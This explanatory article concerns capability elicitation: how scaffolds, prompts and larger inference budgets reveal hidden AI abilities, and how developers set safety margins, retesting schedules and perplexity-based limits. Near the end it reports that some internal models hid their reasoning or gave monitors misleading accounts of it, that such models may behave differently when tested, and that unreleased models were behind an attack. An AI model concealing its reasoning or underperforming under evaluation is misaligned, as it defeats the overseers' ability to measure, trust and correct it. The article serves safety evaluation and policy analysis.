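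"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates how much more training compute would be needed to match the improvement from each method. For most of the methods, it was more than 5 times as much. Epoch AI's summary of the same name puts the typical range at 5 to 30 times. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so many more people could afford these improvements than could afford to train a leading model.

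If the computation behind the leading models grows fivefold a year, a gain of $G$ also equals $\ln G / \ln 5$ years of growth. A gain of 5 then equals one year, a gain of 9 about 1.4 years and a gain of 20 about 1.9 years, but only on the tasks that the method improves. These figures are too high if developers are also learning to use computation more efficiently. If better algorithms made each unit of computation three times as effective every year, effective computation would grow fifteenfold a year, and a gain of 20 would equal only 13 months of growth.

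### Why one method can have very different gains

The highest figure for a method often comes from the benchmark that suits it best. Solved examples produced a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE but only about 2 on two other benchmarks. Toolformer did not translate significantly better, even though one of its tools was a translation system. On the tasks where it did improve, the tools may have supplied part of the ability.

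InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 reflects a very large improvement at following instructions. The model gained nothing on many other language benchmarks, so it didn't match a model trained with 3,900 times the computation in general. The figure is so large because more training on text prediction is a very inefficient way to get a model to follow instructions.

Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate, but they think the estimates are informative together. They calculated each gain at the model size used in the paper that introduced the method, and a method's value can change with size. Chain of thought produced smaller gains when they repeated the calculation on more recent models. They did not count the engineers' time, and they could not calculate a gain for tasks that a model cannot attempt on its own, such as operating laboratory equipment.

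The gains can't be multiplied together either. Chain-of-thought prompts usually contain solved examples, so combining the two would not give a gain of 9 times 26. Researchers also tend to publish methods that work, on benchmarks where they work, so the survey is better evidence of what a successful method can add than of what a typical attempt adds.

### Smaller gains after good post-training

In March 2024, METR reported a test of several improvements on the same 195 tasks, which fell into 12 groups and included simple programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web. A basic agent scored 5% with GPT-4's base model and 30% with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. This agent scored 38%.

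OpenAI's post-training raised scores about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best agent. METR's own work added eight points, which was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about six points, so if the errors were independent, the data would fit anything from no gain to a gain of 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent.

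The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Many of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey started from a model with little or no fine-tuning, as METR's first step did. They estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training computation as GPT-3.5. By that measure, OpenAI's post-training had a compute-equivalent gain of very roughly 10, well within the survey's range. METR's additional eight points came after OpenAI had already made the easy improvements, and they were worth only about a doubling of computation, if each doubling adds the same number of points.

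The tests also differed. Davidson and colleagues judged each method by its results on benchmarks that suited it, whereas METR averaged over tasks that its improvements may not have helped.

METR lists reasons why its figures could be wrong in either direction. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure may be too low and the estimated effect of OpenAI's post-training too high. It also skipped some groups of tasks when a similar agent had failed every task it tried in the group, which probably exaggerated the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights, and it did not try some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. It expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

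Two popular open-source agents scored noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. A tester who used either as the baseline would have found a larger gap, but only because that baseline was poor.

### What better scaffolds add to newer models

In early 2025, the choice of scaffold still made a large difference in programming. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple scaffold, while the best public system known to use that model solved 62.2%.

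Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the leading model would solve 54% of tasks with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. The simple-scaffold forecast was much too low, since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 76.8% with a minimal scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, likewise cites a score of about 74% for a minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out recent progress in using more computation per task.

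Models now seem to do on their own much of what elaborate scaffolds once did for them. But the gap has narrowed partly because scores can't exceed 100%. A scaffold can add 29 points to a model that scores 33%, but at most 25 to one that scores 75%.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller gap on Cybench, a set of security exercises, with scores of 55% using a simple scaffold and 66% using a better one. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into improving Cybench scores. A small measured gap may therefore mean only that few people have looked for a better method.

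METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its own general scaffolds with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each built for its maker's own models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The researcher recalculated each comparison many times with randomly resampled data. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the recalculations. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon with Codex than with METR's more complex scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

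The commercial agents made some mistakes that reflect their usual role as assistants. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much these products help a programmer who checks in and corrects them.

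METR's test could also have missed a modest gain. A reply to a critical LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, accepts that the confidence intervals on METR's time horizons are wide and that METR has too few long tasks. The researcher who ran the comparison thought small changes to the commercial agents might improve them moderately, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also do better, though probably not by more than a factor of two in time horizon.

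Another comparison found a much larger effect. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each on 139 questions from GAIA, the test for AI assistants. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was six points for GPT-5.5 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.7. After Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, the gap for Opus rose to 28 points.

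Starace predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold. This was true of the easier questions in some comparisons, but on the harder ones the strongest Claude model gained the most from structure once faulty attempts were excluded. This result is a counterexample to the idea that scaffolds matter less with every new model.

However, the size of the effect may not carry over to normal use. Starace turned the models' reasoning modes off to save money, and those modes might have provided some of the same benefit as a scaffold that makes a model plan before it acts. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools. Because the measure is the best of three scores minus the worst, chance alone would produce some gap.

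*Harness Engineering* hypothesizes that success rises with the complexity of the scaffold, but with diminishing returns. The evidence it cites includes a test of separate components in which long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools added 3.3, and a new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3.

### Larger inference budgets

METR's comparison of scaffolds gave both sides the same number of tokens. Testers sometimes find much larger gains when they raise that limit.

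In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They let models work for millions of tokens, summarised the record when it became too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. The table lists the average gain for six models compared with their results under the limits typical of published tests.

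| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |

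The typical token limits on the two software benchmarks were already generous, which helps explain the small gains there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but from a starting limit of only one million tokens. Both results can be right, because the size of the gap depends on how many tokens the original test allowed.

The two largest gains should be treated with some caution. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each submission was right, but 8.3 points when it wasn't. Even without that feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, as in pass@$k$. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

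AISI's clearest evidence of a large gap comes from hacking exercises, where a model can usually check whether it has succeeded. AISI measures an exercise's length by how long it would take an expert, then finds the length that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this length increased from about two hours to about 14 when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million.

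A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with a limit below 30 million tokens.

AISI had earlier estimated that the length of exercise models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the increase from two hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings, would take about 13 months. The extra tokens are also affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run at the 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the highest below $60.

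The gap also seems to be widening in this field. AISI measured about 60% faster progress across models released over the past year when it tested them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Testing with only the smaller budget would have underestimated each new model by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on several other benchmarks, where newer models used large budgets better and solved harder tasks with them.

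### Limits to longer thinking

Extra computation becomes less effective as the budget grows. In AISI's hacking exercises, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much extra computation as the one before. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on simulated network attacks had not levelled off, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. On HealthBench, by contrast, where models can't test their answers to medical questions by running them, all six models levelled off before the typical limit of 16,000 tokens.

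MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who cuts training computation by a factor of ten needs about 25 times as much inference computation to make up for it. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the inference budget has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5. However, in every period MIRI examined, performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Models trained with more computation also did better at every inference budget.

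How a model uses its tokens also matters. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, tested three small models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B solved 23% without written reasoning and 63% with 6,000 tokens of it, but only 67% with 24,000. When the researchers divided 24,000 tokens among three separate attempts and a final call that combined them, the model solved 80%.

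The advantage over one long attempt is only four problems, and the weakest of the three models gained nothing from the change. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with curves that level off, since the plateau may reflect the limit of one way of using the model rather than the limit of the model itself.

### Is the gap growing?

One argument that the gap is growing is that competition leads AI companies to put far more effort into building the next model than into exploring the ones they have. Each new model arrives before anyone has fully studied its predecessor, so unexplored ability could build up with every release. Published research may also make models seem weaker than they are. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a "publication elicitation gap", in which academic claims about what models can do lag behind because of slow publication, limited access and incomplete reporting.

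The main reply is that reinforcement learning has already captured many of the easy gains. This training teaches a model to solve problems within the budget it will have when deployed, so a clever prompt should add little on similar problems with a similar budget. METR's results for coding agents fit this view, as does the high score of the minimal scaffold on SWE-bench Verified.

The reply is weaker for tasks where success is hard to check, such as running a small business, because companies have trained models less on them. Testers can set a cautious upper limit by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do these tasks as well as it does equally difficult tasks it has trained on heavily. This is a sensible working rule, but it requires judging which tasks are equally difficult, and it doesn't account for methods that would improve the heavily trained tasks too.

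People who think the remaining gap is modest accept that heavy spending on inference could still help. One informal estimate, made after GPT-5's release in August 2025, is that such spending might give people the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but at a somewhat impractical cost. AISI's hacking results imply a similar lead of about 13 months at a practical cost of around $10 a run. The lead would be shorter if progress is as fast as AISI's results at larger budgets suggest.

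Sceptics also ask for an example of something useful that current models could do but nobody has yet got them to do. The challenge is fair, but failing to meet it is weak evidence that no such ability exists, because few people could have named GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic before users discovered it. The success of reasoning models in late 2024 also showed that post-training could still bring large gains, even if some of those gains were new abilities rather than hidden ones.

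A better test would be to take the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago and see whether today's methods can raise them to today's scores. McFadyen and colleagues partly did this by giving models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same scaffold and the same large budgets. The newer models still solved more tasks on every benchmark in that comparison, so larger budgets can't explain all the recent progress, although a scaffold designed around an older model's weaknesses might close more of the gap.

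The evidence is mixed because the gap has several parts. The benefit of an elaborate scaffold has probably shrunk since early 2025 for programming tasks with a fixed budget, while the benefit of a larger budget has grown for long hacking tasks. A new kind of task can also open a wide gap again. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose by more than a third once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

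Forecasts of future gains are little more than guesses. Davidson and colleagues expected researchers to keep finding enhancements and combining them, but did not know how much the combinations would add. In a project for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to extend the Davidson survey into a trend over time. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different methods combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities, because average gains on ordinary benchmarks may be a poor guide to gains in dangerous abilities.

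## What hidden abilities mean for learning from deployment

Even a small elicitation gap matters if the hidden ability is dangerous. Gradual release depends on seeing problems while they are still minor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first plan for catastrophic risks, said that practical experience with iterative deployment had helped the company improve its safety measures. Hidden abilities are a reason to doubt that such experience is enough.

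1. Gradual release leads people to correct the problems they observe.
2. People may first observe an ability long after a model's release, and may then find it all at once.
3. A dangerous ability may therefore be in a released model before anyone has prepared for it.

Whether this causes harm depends on who finds the ability first and how quickly defenders respond. Suppose defenders find it $d$ weeks after release and need $r$ more weeks to protect people, while someone who wants to misuse it finds it $a$ weeks after release. That person has $d + r - a$ weeks to use it, or none if the result is negative. For example, if defenders find the ability in week 6 and need two weeks to protect people, a criminal who finds it in week 3 has five weeks to use it, but one who finds it in week 10 is too late.

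People who distrust gradual release accept all three steps. Those who favour wide release mostly dispute the second, because they expect millions of users to find abilities quickly, while models are still too weak to do much damage. A third group accepts that abilities can stay hidden but thinks developers can still prepare, since they can plan for a jump in ability without knowing what form it will take.

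### Models that nobody can recall

Several AI companies use capability thresholds, which require a developer to add safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability in testing. The tests measure observed capability, so a model with a large latent ability can fall below the threshold, and the developer can release it with safeguards meant for a weaker system.

If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model later. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that the developer can't correct, so $r$ in the formula above has no upper limit.

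Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why testing cannot fully solve this. A developer can estimate how dangerous its users might be by having a "bounding adversary" test the model. This is a team at least as capable of causing harm with the model as the users are, so if the team fails, the users should fail too. This works for a known group of customers over a few months. But post-training and scaffolding methods might improve radically, which would make open models much more dangerous. The essay concludes that a developer probably cannot assemble a team that stands in for the whole machine learning research community.

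Users of an open model released today will be able to apply any technique invented over the following years and run the model on cheaper hardware. They can also fine-tune it freely, and fine-tuning was among the most reliable ways to recover hidden abilities in the laboratory.

Supporters of open release can answer that if a new method makes a three-year-old model good at hacking, the latest models are probably better still, and security teams have been using them to find and repair flaws. This is a good answer if the latest models are just as easy to misuse, but it is weaker if their developers monitor them and block dangerous requests, because the old open model may then be the best tool a criminal can use freely.

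### Release as a search by millions of people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in February 2023 that a gradual transition to powerful AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. He also argued that developers learn best through short cycles of releasing systems and correcting them.

Hidden abilities can strengthen this case, because if a company's own tests miss some abilities, it needs more people to look for them. Suppose a person using a model has a one in 100,000 chance each day of finding a certain ability by chance. A hundred testers working for a month would have about a 3% chance of finding it. Among a million users, about ten would find it on the first day. Amodei drew the same lesson from GPT-3's surprises.

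The timing of these discoveries also matters. When players of AI Dungeon got GPT-3 to work through multiplication in steps, the model was too unreliable to do much harm with the skill. Researchers could then try the method on every later model. If companies had kept all their models private until 2026, the public might have encountered several years of such discoveries at once.

But the search covers some abilities much better than others. Users can check a chess move in seconds, but few of them would know if a model had designed a working pathogen. When a model refuses to help with hacking, its refusals also hide its hacking ability more effectively from honest users than from people determined to get around them. The first person to find one of the most dangerous abilities may therefore not want to report it.

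Weak models don't reveal every hidden ability either, because some methods work only on larger models. Wide release most shortens the delay in discovering abilities that are easy to recognise and already work in today's models.

### Planning for a jump of limited size

Some jumps in ability are tolerable if developers allow a large enough safety margin for them. METR recommends adding such a margin to test results to cover what further post-training could unlock. The developer may improve the model before its next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders may also improve it, particularly if they steal the weights.

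Let $S$ be a model's measured score, $D$ the score at which it would become dangerous, and $M$ the margin. The developer can go ahead without further safeguards only if

$$S + M < D.$$

The margin holds if better methods add no more than $M$ before the next test.

METR's measurements can illustrate a margin that is large enough. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 45% on METR's tasks, an invented figure, and the developer sets a margin of ten points. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 30% with a basic agent, so the score plus the margin, $S + M$, is 40% and the developer goes ahead. METR's further work raised the score to 38%, with a margin of error reaching up to 44%, which is still below the danger level.

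AISI's hacking exercises show how a safety margin can be too small. Suppose a model counts as dangerous once it can complete exercises that take an expert eight hours. When AISI limited the best recent models to 2.5 million tokens, they could complete exercises that take an expert about two hours. A developer who allows for a threefold improvement would assume such a model could manage six-hour exercises, and would release it. Anyone who then raised the limit to 50 million tokens would have a model that could complete exercises of about 14 hours, well above the eight-hour threshold.

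A sevenfold margin would have covered the gain, but testing with 50 million tokens in the first place would have been better, and it would have been cheap. Developers should include known, affordable methods in the test and save the margin for methods nobody has thought of yet.

The size of the margin needed also depends on which version of the model the tester measures. If METR had measured only GPT-4's base model, which scored 5%, a ten-point margin would have allowed for a score of up to 15%, but the model eventually scored 38%.

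No formula gives the right margin $M$. A developer can look at past gains, but those came from methods people have already found, on models that may differ from the next one. An extremely cautious margin would stop the test from separating safe models from dangerous ones. With a danger level of 45% and a margin of 40 points, for example, any model that scored 5% or more would need the strictest safeguards.

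Developers can also act on a risk before they have measured it precisely. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. It based this on a few days of test results and expert opinion. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed the model at that level on 1 September, based on further evaluations. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

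OpenAI therefore had more than three weeks to prepare between the warning and the finding. This is how a margin should work, although the company expressed it as a doubt rather than a number. The case is a favourable one, because OpenAI was already testing for hacking and the ability showed up in those tests. Developers cannot have such a doubt about an ability that nobody has a test for.

### Testing for what a model could do

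A margin is only as good as the score a developer adds it to. Measuring a model exactly as it stands would understate the risk, so METR (2024) published guidelines for getting a score that represents what the model could do with a plausible amount of further post-training.

The method depends on separating failures that occur because a task is too hard for the model from failures that a little work would remove, such as misunderstanding how to submit an answer. METR calls the second kind spurious. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's founder described a protocol in which testers first run the model on development tasks and remove the spurious failures. They then run it on separate test tasks and look for signs that something is still holding it back. Keeping the two sets separate prevents testers from tuning a scaffold to the tasks that produce the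 final score.

Some spurious failures will still appear in the final test, and testers have to decide how to count them. Suppose a model passes 30 tasks out of 100, and the testers judge 20 of its 70 failures to be spurious. If they count all 20 as passes, the score is 50%. One informal estimate, based on experience with earlier models, is that about half of such failures can be fixed with little effort. Counting only that half as passes would give 40%. The ten-point difference is as large as the margin in the GPT-4 example.

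METR acknowledges that its guidelines can produce scores that are too high if testers wrongly treat a real limitation as spurious, or too low if a weakness that developers could easily fix never appears as a distinct failure. For example, a model might reason slightly worse than it could on every task, which gives testers no specific failure to correct. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this work within a month, but warned that reading and fixing failures takes a lot of labour.

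Even a month of careful work cannot prove that an ability is absent, as the laboratory experiments on circuit-broken models showed.

### When to test again

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement in the framework that any one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a frontier model can do. The company plans to run cheap automated tests often and more rigorous "deep dives" less often. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also promises further work on elicitation techniques for risks that it does not yet formally track. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the document gives no details of the capability tests, so outsiders cannot judge from it how hard the testers will try.

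Other companies' early policies set a schedule for testing. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computation or every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents.

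The three-month rule is the important one for hidden abilities because a rule based only on computation would never require a second test of an unchanged model. But three months can be too long. Greenblatt's scaffold for GPT-4o appeared about five weeks after the model's release, so a test at three months would have come nearly two months after his result. The second test also helps only if the testers use the new method.

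Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would, and must include a safety margin for abilities that their tests missed and for improvements after the assessment. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar California law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. The code's standard is sensible when the potential misuser is a customer with a known budget, but it is much harder to apply to open weights, for the reason that Redwood Research gives.

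Redwood Research suggests two responses when conditions keep changing. A developer can forecast how far methods will improve. It can also keep a fixed test version of the system, set up to be at least as dangerous as the one in use, and repeat the evaluations on it as conditions change. The second proposal would suit cases like Greenblatt's if the developer ran the tests as soon as a new method was published, rather than on a schedule.

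For an open model, a bad result on the second test comes too late to change the release, but it can still be a useful warning. If testers find that the model has become good at exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, companies can hurry to fix flaws of that kind, and governments can stop assuming that only experts can exploit them.

Developers also need a way to improve their tests without weakening them. A poor test can force a company into expensive precautions against a risk that might not exist, which is a good reason to replace it. But in an example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) warns against changing tests in response to a model crossing a threshold, because the developer is then under intense pressure to design tests that give the result it wants. METR recommends scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public.

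That warning became topical in August 2026, when *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. The company was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, so it does not appear to have been avoiding the burden of safety measures. Still, when a developer rewrites its rules just as a model approaches their limit, the public has to trust its motives, and outside review would make that easier.

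### Looking for hidden abilities on purpose

If late discoveries cause large jumps, one response is to look for hidden abilities as early as possible. In the invented series of five releases, finding the better method early cut a jump from 42 points to three. Early discovery also lets society gain experience with an ability while it is still weak.

Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR grew, argued in July 2023 that sharing information about what language models and agents can do reduces risk overall, even though it may attract more investment. He thought that if people neglected agents then, others might improve them very quickly later, using much stronger models.

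The objection to this work is that it also speeds up AI. A comment on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that people who test models face a dilemma. If they fail to bring out the relevant abilities, they create unwarranted confidence that things are fine, but if they succeed, they are doing competitive elicitation in public, and any company can use the results.

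OpenAI's history supports the second half of that dilemma. In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-4 turned out to make good use of chain of thought. This motivated OpenAI to develop the ability deliberately, which led to modern reasoning models. A discovery about an existing model thus helped to produce a much more capable line of new ones. However, the companies might have built such models almost as soon without any public research.

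Testers can avoid part of the dilemma by publishing a score without the method behind it. A government needs to know that a model can break into a company network, but it doesn't need the scaffold that the model used. However, outside researchers cannot check a result that they cannot reproduce. Competitors who see a high score also learn that a better method exists, which may be enough to start them looking for it.

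The case for early elicitation is strongest for narrow, dangerous skills, which are also the ones ordinary users are least likely to report. Privately testing the limits of a model's ability to design weapons gives developers information they need before release and helps competitors very little. Building a general scaffold for office tasks, by contrast, speeds up a product that many companies are already trying to build, and its safety benefit is indirect.

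### A limit based on the underlying model

In his essay, Pachocki separates the training that creates a model's latent capabilities from the later work of eliciting them. He wants developers to compare and limit the results of that training by measuring how well the base model predicts text it has not seen, a test that does not depend on anyone finding the right prompt.

If the model gives the actual next token $x_i$ a probability $p(x_i)$, based on the text before it, then over $N$ tokens

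$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i).$$

A lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's figures are for a sample of its internal code. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
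|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive use of chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that he cannot predict |

Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of a model's chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour. He also wants shared rules for testing such models to be ready by the time anyone first uses the models. He admits that developers may not yet be testing for the abilities that appear next.

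For hidden abilities, a limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on test scores. A developer can calculate perplexity soon after training, before anyone has built a scaffold, and a poor prompt cannot make the model look less capable. The limit would apply even if every tester had missed the dangerous skill.

But perplexity doesn't show which skills a model has. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A developer that reached 0.70 would know that its model was probably more capable than any before it, but would still have to search for its abilities.

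Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from elicitation. Pachocki lists this as one weakness of his proposal, since chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own graph, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

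Comparing companies is also difficult because the score depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divided text into tokens in the same way. Measuring the error per byte would remove the effect of tokenization, but the companies would still need to use the same test data. According to Zvi, Anthropic prefers tests of capability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open models would accept a shared limit.

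A week after the essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* backed thresholds that combine perplexity with other evaluations. It proposed that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. Combining the measures makes sense because perplexity misses gains from better methods, while capability tests miss whatever the testers cannot elicit. Together they would still miss gains from methods invented after the tests, so developers would also need a safety margin.

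### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, describes a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

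Internal use would keep a dangerous hidden ability away from criminals, and the developer could switch the model off everywhere at once. But it would end the public search for abilities. In the earlier example, a million users find the ability on the first day, while three thousand employees would take about a month on average.

Employees could shorten that delay because they can fine-tune the model, study its base version and use far more computation on a single problem than most customers could afford. The move to reasoning models came from inside the companies. But employees mostly use models for the company's own work, and they may share assumptions about what is worth trying. The AI Dungeon players tried something different partly because they had different aims from OpenAI's researchers.

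A private model can also cause harm without any outside user. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, likewise describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

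Monitoring may become less reliable at the same time. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for their human monitors. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. If a model performs differently during tests, employees could underestimate its abilities even if many of them are looking.

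Long periods of internal use would also eliminate the small steps that make gradual release attractive. If a company keeps three generations of models private and then releases the fourth, the public faces all the improvement at once, along with any methods employees developed in the meantime. Publishing test results regularly would reduce the surprise, and outside testers with full access could check those results, but neither would give people practice living with the abilities.

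Companies could instead offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also describes this option in its account of the Axios report. Limited access would bring back some of the public search for hidden abilities, but mainly in the work those products cover. Mathematicians, for example, would soon learn whether the model could prove theorems, but would have little reason to test whether it could break into a bank's computer systems.
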